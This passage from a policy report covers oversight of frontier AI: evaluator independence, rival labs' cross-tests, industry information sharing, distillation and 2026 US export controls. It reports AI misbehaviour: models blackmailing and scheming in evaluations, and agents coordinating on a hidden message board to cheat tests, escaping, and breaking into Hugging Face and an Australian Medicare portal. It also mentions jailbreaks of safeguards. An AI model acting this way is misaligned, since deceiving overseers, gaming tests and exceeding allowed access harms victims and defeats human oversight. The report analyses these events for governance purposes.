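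| The Accord | Six signatories | The company | No set penalty |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission, which can examine a model itself or appoint experts | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 813, early 2025 version | Developers that seek certification | The developer, from bodies the state has approved | No legal defence based on certification in injury lawsuits |

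The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can fine a company that refuses. A fine of 3% would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. METR has no comparable power if a developer withdraws its invitation. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission's power over a model kept for internal research is less clear. METR's November report suggests that the most important models may be in that group.

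California's version of certification would have rewarded certified developers by letting them cite their certificates as a defence if someone sued over an injury. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient body, so the scheme depended on how strictly the state supervised those bodies. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, Assembly Bill 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let people report auditors' misconduct.

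States can also sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary evaluator never sees, but usually long after the event.

### When a few evaluators depend on a few developers

Inspection is much more practical when there are only a few large developers. Embedding six evaluators in each company would take 18 people for three frontier developers and 180 for 30. People with the necessary skills are scarce, and many already work for the developers. A small group of evaluators can also learn each company's systems well and notice when the company changes its account.

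AI companies already differ in how much outside inspection they allow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Concentration therefore helps only if the most capable companies admit evaluators.

The disadvantage of concentration is that the evaluator depends heavily on each developer. Suppose an evaluator divides its work equally among n developers and believes that a damaging report about one of them has a probability p of ending its access to that developer. Its expected loss is p/n of its work. If p is 30%, the expected loss is 10% with three developers and 3% with ten. It could be much larger if the other developers also became reluctant to admit a harsh critic. An evaluator working with three developers therefore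 has more reason to soften a finding than one working with ten, even if all of them treat it well.

If the proposal to stop embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once applied to whole organisations, an evaluator would depend entirely on one developer and could not compare one company's progress with another's. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could keep separate teams, as it already does for confidential projects. The companies' concern about leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

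Evaluators also have some leverage over developers because they are scarce. Few organisations have METR's reputation, so if it left Anthropic and explained why, the company would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. That leverage will shrink as more evaluators enter the field, unless someone other than the developer chooses among them. Public funding, which Anthropic favours, would make evaluators less financially dependent on developers, but a developer could still withdraw a critic's access unless the law guaranteed it.

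## What rival developers tell one another about tests, copying and incidents

Many of the people best able to examine a frontier model work for its developer's competitors. Rivals could therefore ease the shortage of outside evaluators by testing each other's models, and they could warn each other about attacks and accidents. The leading American developers have tried both, but so far they have been more open about outside threats than about their own failures.

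### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their public programming interfaces, and both relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Neither tested the other's unreleased models, and GPT-5 came out too late to be included. Anthropic's researchers could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which ruled out some of their tests. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

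Anthropic mainly tested how models behave under pressure or temptation. A version of Claude Opus 4 invented difficult situations and played the people in them. Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Claude or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a separate fictional scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the others'.

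OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions, resisted manipulation, invented facts or schemed. Both models and o3 got perfect scores for protecting a secret password. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. This kept their errors low, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in a test about real people. To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 situations with conflicting goals and checked whether it misbehaved and then lied about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates, and the two companies' models barely differed overall.

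Some of each company's tests favoured the other company's models. OpenAI's testers had developed many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, so the prompts targeted those models' weaknesses rather than Claude's. Anthropic had similarly built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Other problems worked against the other company's models. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only setup designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards), and OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against OpenAI's reasoning models. Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models.

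The exercise was still useful, since each company learned about faults in its own models and tests. But a paying customer could have run much of it, apart from the tests that needed relaxed filters. It also revealed nothing about models still in development, so it could not have reassured a rival worried about a hidden lead.

### Why the tests did not become routine

Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken a ban on using Claude to improve competing products. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba says the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic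 Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But in the paper he wrote with Bowman and colleagues, they expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because the exercises take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort.

The companies tried again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* places the attempt before the security incidents of 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, writing for an investor site, suspects that the lawyers worried about trade secrets and liability, which is a reasonable guess.

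Elon Musk has since proposed cross-testing as well. He argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. He meant this liability as an advantage, since it would make warnings hard to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers a good reason not to invite a warning. A company that refuses to take part has no such warning on file, so voluntary testing puts the more careful company at a legal disadvantage. Requiring every developer to take part would remove that disadvantage.

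### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers launched in July 2023 to work together on safety and security. Meserole (2026), its executive director, named six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what the agreement would cover, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

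According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threat information covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind an attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model.

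Accidents are not a separate category, so if a model escapes its test environment, the developer could tell other members that the model is capable of escaping without telling them that it did. The Forum covers incidents separately in slides on the website of NIST, the American standards agency. The slides describe incident reporting as one-way communication after the event, usually from a company to an authority, and incident response as a real-time exchange between the people affected. A rival would therefore learn from an incident report only if the authority passed it on.

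Outsiders can confirm very little about how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer, but this is an industry body's account of its own members. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an internet forum, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so readers can't tell how anyone would enforce it, if at all. It is reasonable to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, but harder to justify secrecy about the agreement's general terms or a yearly count of warnings sent and acted on.

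### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, members began using the Forum to counter unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would share their methods of detecting it and information about users who broke their terms. Their main concern was copying by Chinese developers.

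Anthropic had published its own accusation in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

These figures average under 700 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary use, so one company may struggle to recognise a copier from its own records. Pooling the records should help. If three developers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting the same network of accounts, the chance that at least one would spot it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Any developer that spotted it could then warn the others.

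The alleged volume of exchanges is large enough to matter. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper of January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to teach smaller models to reason. But even an accurate count of exchanges would not prove that a company trained on them or show how much its model improved as a result. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* claims that distilled models may reach 80% to 90% of a frontier model's performance, but the article is unsigned and appears on an obscure site, and the percentage depends heavily on the test.

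DeepSeek, which had earlier been accused of copying OpenAI's models, told reviewers of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models. It accepted that the underlying model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. A model can pick up phrases typical of ChatGPT this way without anyone deliberately collecting them, so copying is difficult to prove from a model's style. The strongest evidence is in the accuser's account records and the accused company's training data, which outsiders cannot examine.

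Outsiders can at least track how far open models lag behind closed ones. If distillation explains much of the open developers' progress, effective cooperation against it should increase the lag. The wider gaps seen in autumn 2026 are consistent with this, but harder tests and restricted releases could also explain them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage of the later investigations give most of the dates.

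| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| By 24 July | OpenAI tells the public | 13 at most |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | 46 |

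OpenAI's agents used a secret message board throughout May and June to swap ideas about cheating on tests, and staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff later spotted an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the misconduct continued. The newspaper's order of events suggests that staff found the escape before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI had a chance to warn other companies that its agents could get out.

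Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A victim can notice an intrusion but may need the developer's records to find out whose agents were responsible. Identifying them is easier when there are few developers, because a victim can ask three companies to search their records. It could not realistically ask everyone who runs an open-weight model, and the model's developer would usually have no records of how others used it.

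A private warning through the Forum would leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI alerted its rivals before its public announcement, which came within four days of the finding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported on 24 July that the company was still investigating.

Fortune (2026) reported that week that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. In August METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran the unreleased model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The first account correctly identified who was responsible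 but not why the attack had happened. Other developers needed to know quickly who was responsible so that they could check their own test environments, but they could wait longer to learn why.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and said nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The reports revealed much more than a company would normally publish about a security failure. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* calls the investigations limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions unanswered.

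The law did little to fill those gaps. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That threshold is surprisingly high if it excludes an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. OpenAI notified European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of recent incidents through researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims, which suggests that mandatory reporting contributed little.

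### The Medicare portal

Notification took much longer in Australia. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the similar incidents that developers admitted to after the Hugging Face breach. An AI agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September.

That delay could include the time the developer took to notice the problem, the time it took to establish what had happened, and the time it waited before telling the government. The two dates alone don't show how long each part took. If the developer spent eleven weeks finding the problem and reported it within a few days, it needs better monitoring. If it found the problem in a week but said nothing until September, the failure was a lack of candour, which better monitoring would not have fixed.

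A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident only limits how long the company can stay silent afterwards. It may even give the company a reason not to look too hard. A legal duty to keep and regularly review records of what agents do outside their test environments would also address slow detection. The Australian government could have acted on an early warning, even without a full explanation, by checking its own systems for signs of access.

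### Why companies share threats more readily than failures

Each company benefits when its rivals are better at stopping a common attacker. A copier that loses access to Claude may turn to ChatGPT, so OpenAI wants to know what Anthropic has seen, and Anthropic expects similar information in return. Sharing a warning also does the sender little harm, since the warning presents it as a victim. The 2014 antitrust statement gives companies some assurance that sharing technical information about threats is lawful.

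A company that reports its own failure gives competitors something to use against it. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, experts told Fortune that the models might have passed the point at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development. In November, California cited the breach in its lawsuit. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that responsible sharing needs clearer frameworks and protections. Protecting the warning itself makes sense, but protecting a company from liability for the underlying harm would be harder to defend, because it would weaken the reason to prevent accidents.

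Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in lawsuits and lost customers. Concealing it costs a larger amount, C, if the incident comes to light anyway, which happens with probability q. A company that considers only these costs will disclose if

q > D/C.

If C is 2.5 times D, the company discloses when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. Hugging Face had already published by the time OpenAI identified its agents, so the chance of exposure was high. OpenAI might have been as candid about an incident nobody else had noticed, but its conduct in July is weak evidence of that.

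The condition also suggests why one disclosure may lead to others. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models had not technically escaped, because Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake. By mid-August, Axios writes, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents. Once journalists, customers and victims were looking for such cases, each company had more reason to expect exposure. Companies may also have searched their records more carefully after seeing what happened at OpenAI, and reported incidents they had only just discovered.

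Legal protection would lower D, and penalties for concealment would raise C. More thorough records and outside evaluators would raise q. Having few developers may also raise q, because if two of three possible culprits credibly deny involvement, suspicion falls on the third.

| Exchange | Benefit to the company that shares | Legal exposure | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tests | A rival may find faults that its own tests missed | A written warning could help a plaintiff later | Results on released models, though not always with the same access |
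| Jailbreaks and threats | It receives similar warnings in return | Low if the information is technical | Almost nothing |
| Signs of distillation | It protects its sales and its lead | Higher if rivals agree to refuse the same customer | The accusations and denials, but rarely the evidence |
| Its own incidents | It can explain the event first and help prevent a wider backlash | High | Victims' records and any independent investigation |

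Cooperation against copying is probably easier to sustain than cooperation on tests or incidents, because the companies' commercial interests coincide, but its public benefit is the least certain of the three. Preventing distillation may stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to models with weaker safeguards, but it also protects the leading companies from cheaper competitors. If those companies used shared evidence to agree on which customers to refuse, a court might treat this as a group boycott. The legal risk would be lower if they shared the evidence and each decided separately.

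### Who would be left out

Even with few frontier developers, the existing information-sharing groups leave out companies that need warnings. The Forum's six members in June did not include SpaceXAI, Nvidia or Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July incident.

Other groups are forming with different members. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that the Accord's signatories, who include SpaceXAI and Nvidia but not Amazon or Microsoft, have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes the Nvidia-linked Open Secure AI Alliance's plans to share findings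 about AI agents. When groups overlap, a warning can reach developers by more routes, but each group may assume that another has passed it on.

If there were many capable developers, a group that included all of them would have trouble keeping its warnings confidential. If each member had an independent 2% chance of leaking a sensitive warning, the warning would leak about 11% of the time from a group of six and about 45% of the time from a group of thirty. The founding members would therefore have good reason to admit only companies with strong security. Small companies and university groups would probably be excluded first, although they have the fewest people to find problems on their own.

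A developer would also have less reason to share a warning when the industry has many developers. Suppose a warning prevents damage worth 30 to the industry, spread evenly, and costs its sender 5. With three developers, the sender avoids 10 in damage, which is more than the warning costs. With thirty, it avoids only 1, so it would stay silent unless it cared about the others or the law required a report. But having few developers also gives each one a reason to withhold warnings, because it stands to win more customers when a rival has an accident.

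The Forum's members suspect some Chinese developers of copying, so they can hardly share their methods for detecting distillation with those companies. But if the same closed group also handles warnings about accidents, Chinese developers won't receive those either, and an accident in China could be just as dangerous as one in California. The Forum could keep information about copying among its members and send urgent safety warnings more widely. The planned incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could carry some of those warnings.

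Publication reaches everyone and suits test methods and finished investigations; Bowman and colleagues recommend it for evaluation materials. It is a poor way to share a flaw that developers haven't fixed, because attackers would read about it too. Developers of open-weight models are in the worst position, since they can't make other people install a fix once the weights are public. They would need the warning before release, when a closed group is least likely to know they need it.

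## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later the American government barred foreigners from both. The order, which cut off customers all over the world, followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards.

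### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a private letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its older models stayed available. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

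Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

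The letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner regardless of country.

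It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

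Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign developers could use access for distillation, which might amount to a slow transfer of technology. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until BIS sends another such letter.

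### Who lost access, and for how long

The controls lasted 18 days, but users got the models back at different times.

| Users | Model | Access returned | Time since 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | 2 weeks |
| The public worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 days |
| The European Union | Anthropic's most powerful model | By 10 September | About 3 months |

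On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For several days, some organisations could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards while the safer one remained unavailable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American.

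The European Union had only just secured an offer of Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June after weeks of negotiation, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had access to the model that month. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) says it had received access, but Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* describes talks still under way when the order came. Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) in September.

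Britain's AI Security Institute and governments in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance reportedly lost access too, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption by 15 June. Some early users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

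Key (2026) observes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the practical disruption was small because Fable had been public for only a few days. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage. The June order also undercut the government's programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the decision showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme.

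### The security case

The government's basic worry was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's safeguards failed badly, attackers could use the same abilities to write working exploits, which they would still have after the model was withdrawn.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an administration official's account that the government had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Amazon was a fairly credible source for the warning because, although it competes with Anthropic, it is also an investor and supplier and stood to lose money if the models failed. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's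 own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call.

The evidence about this particular bypass looks much weaker, at least in Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. A coalition of cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same problem, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Blocking foreign access to a capability that a Chinese model already has protects very little. On 12 June, however, officials could not be sure that nobody would find a more serious bypass.

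Kessler said that assessing such risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. According to Anthropic, the center later tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The order was also badly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a ban on foreigners cuts off defenders as well as attackers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that the government may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were convenient. That would explain the mismatch, since the executive order of 2 June had made testing before release voluntary.

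### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

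Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion. Had the scale existed, officials and the company could at least have argued about the bypass using the same criteria.

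Foreign governments got no comparable promises. The Commerce Department can restrict access again when it considers this appropriate, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the June executive order. Companies are therefore under pressure to submit models for testing, even though doing so is formally voluntary.

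### When the provider chooses who goes first

Staged access can also leave out foreign users, even when no government has ordered it. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to look for and fix flaws in their software. According to Info.sk, the first group had about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, and the only one outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute. By June about 200 institutions in 15 countries had access, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

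Other developers have also restricted access to their models. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group in September, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. Providers don't always make these decisions entirely on their own. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. An excluded customer would have trouble telling whether the provider or the government had excluded it.

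Staged access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model. Organisations outside the programme benefit when a member fixes a browser or an operating system that they also use. But nobody in the programme will fix a Portuguese hospital's in-house software, and the hospital will face the same attackers when the head start ends.

The published criteria do not help such a hospital much. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which would also describe many of those left out. According to Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the European Commission noted in an action plan published on 7 July that non-transparent processes often determine who can use frontier capabilities. Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos 5.2 is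 an improvement in one respect, because outsiders can apply to it.

Earlier access does not guarantee later access either. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first letting the AI Security Institute test it, although American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, and the company had not explained why it did so. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. That conclusion may be premature, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier.

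### What a dependent state or company can do

A customer can lose access to a model because the supplier withdraws it, because the US government restricts one company, or because the US government restricts all American developers. Different precautions protect against different causes.

| Precaution | Supplier withdraws | Order against one company | Order against all American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
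| Contract terms | Notice and compensation | Compensation, if negotiated | Compensation, if negotiated |
| Second American supplier | Service continues | Service continues | No help |
| American model in a domestic data centre | No help | No help | No help |
| Downloaded open weights | Service continues | Service continues | Service continues, perhaps without updates |
| National developer | Service continues | Service continues | Service continues while it has chips |

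Standard contracts give customers little protection. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) says providers often reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it. Many treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from providing the service, though the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer can negotiate for prompt notice, lower fees if the provider falls back on a weaker model, and the right to leave without penalty. But a provider can't give more notice than it receives, and Key says Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes.

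A second American supplier was useful in June because the order named only Anthropic's models. While the EU waited for Mythos, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a Commission spokesman told Axios. But both suppliers answer to the same government. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, and there is a 2% chance of an order that stops all American suppliers. A customer with one American supplier then has a 6.9% chance of losing every model it uses. A second American supplier reduces this to 2.2%, but a third reduces it only to 2.0%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the order. One American and one foreign supplier would reduce it to 0.3%, if the order could not reach the foreign one.

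These figures apply only if the customer can switch. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check which internal tools call which models and what those tools do when a model is unavailable. A tool that automatically adopts the newest model could come to depend on a restricted one without anyone deciding that it should. Solicitors Journal says that avoiding reliance on a single model for a critical process is more useful than improving the contract.

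Hosting an American model in a domestic data centre would not have preserved access in June, though it can keep data in the country and protect against a broken network link abroad. Lutnick's letter covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, and Fable also disappeared from the cloud services that resell it. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would steer public buyers towards European cloud providers, but an American order could still cut off access to an American model running on a European cloud.

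Open weights that a customer has already downloaded are the surest protection against a sudden cutoff, since no one can switch them off remotely. The customer needs the hardware and staff to run them, and has to accept a model some months behind the best. The gap grows if new weights stop arriving. An organisation that starts four months behind the frontier would be ten months behind after six months without new weights. That may be fine for summarising documents, but an organisation defending against cyberattacks would face attackers with newer tools. The strongest open models are Chinese, so relying on future releases also means relying on decisions made in China.

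A national developer such as France's Mistral can keep improving its models during an American cutoff. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* reports that Britain has launched a fund for domestic AI companies and that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, called for Europe to build its own frontier AI. In theory, a national developer is the most complete protection, but it is also the hardest to obtain. No European model has reached the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so for now a country relying on a European developer would keep its access but have less capable models. The developer would also still need chips covered by American export rules. Mistral's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests that independence does not make a developer safer.

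Governments can also bargain for access. The G7 discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and the EU has sent a delegation to the United States to prepare a technology dialogue. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help design such controls so that nobody has to impose them. Unlike any purchase, an agreement could secure notice and an exemption for allied defenders. But it would depend on Washington keeping its word, and Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

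### Whether more developers would remove the dependence

More frontier developers in the United States would make it easier to replace one that failed or turned a customer away. They would offer little protection against government orders, because Lutnick could send a letter to each developer.

Capable developers in several countries would make more difference, because foreign customers could switch and Washington would gain less from a restriction that mainly sent business elsewhere. Solicitors Journal compares the case with the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. Encryption spread anyway, and the rules mostly put American companies at a disadvantage. AI is easier to control for the moment, because the best models run on their providers' computers and usually need a data centre, but this advantage will last only while customers have no comparable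 foreign model.

However, a foreign model that protects customers from an arbitrary cutoff also weakens a justified one. A restriction can delay attackers only until they can get the same capability elsewhere. Open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a restriction of a few weeks, as the official described, could still give defenders useful time, but one lasting years would mostly keep out law-abiding customers. Having more frontier countries and developers also means more governments that could issue their own orders and more safeguards that might fail.

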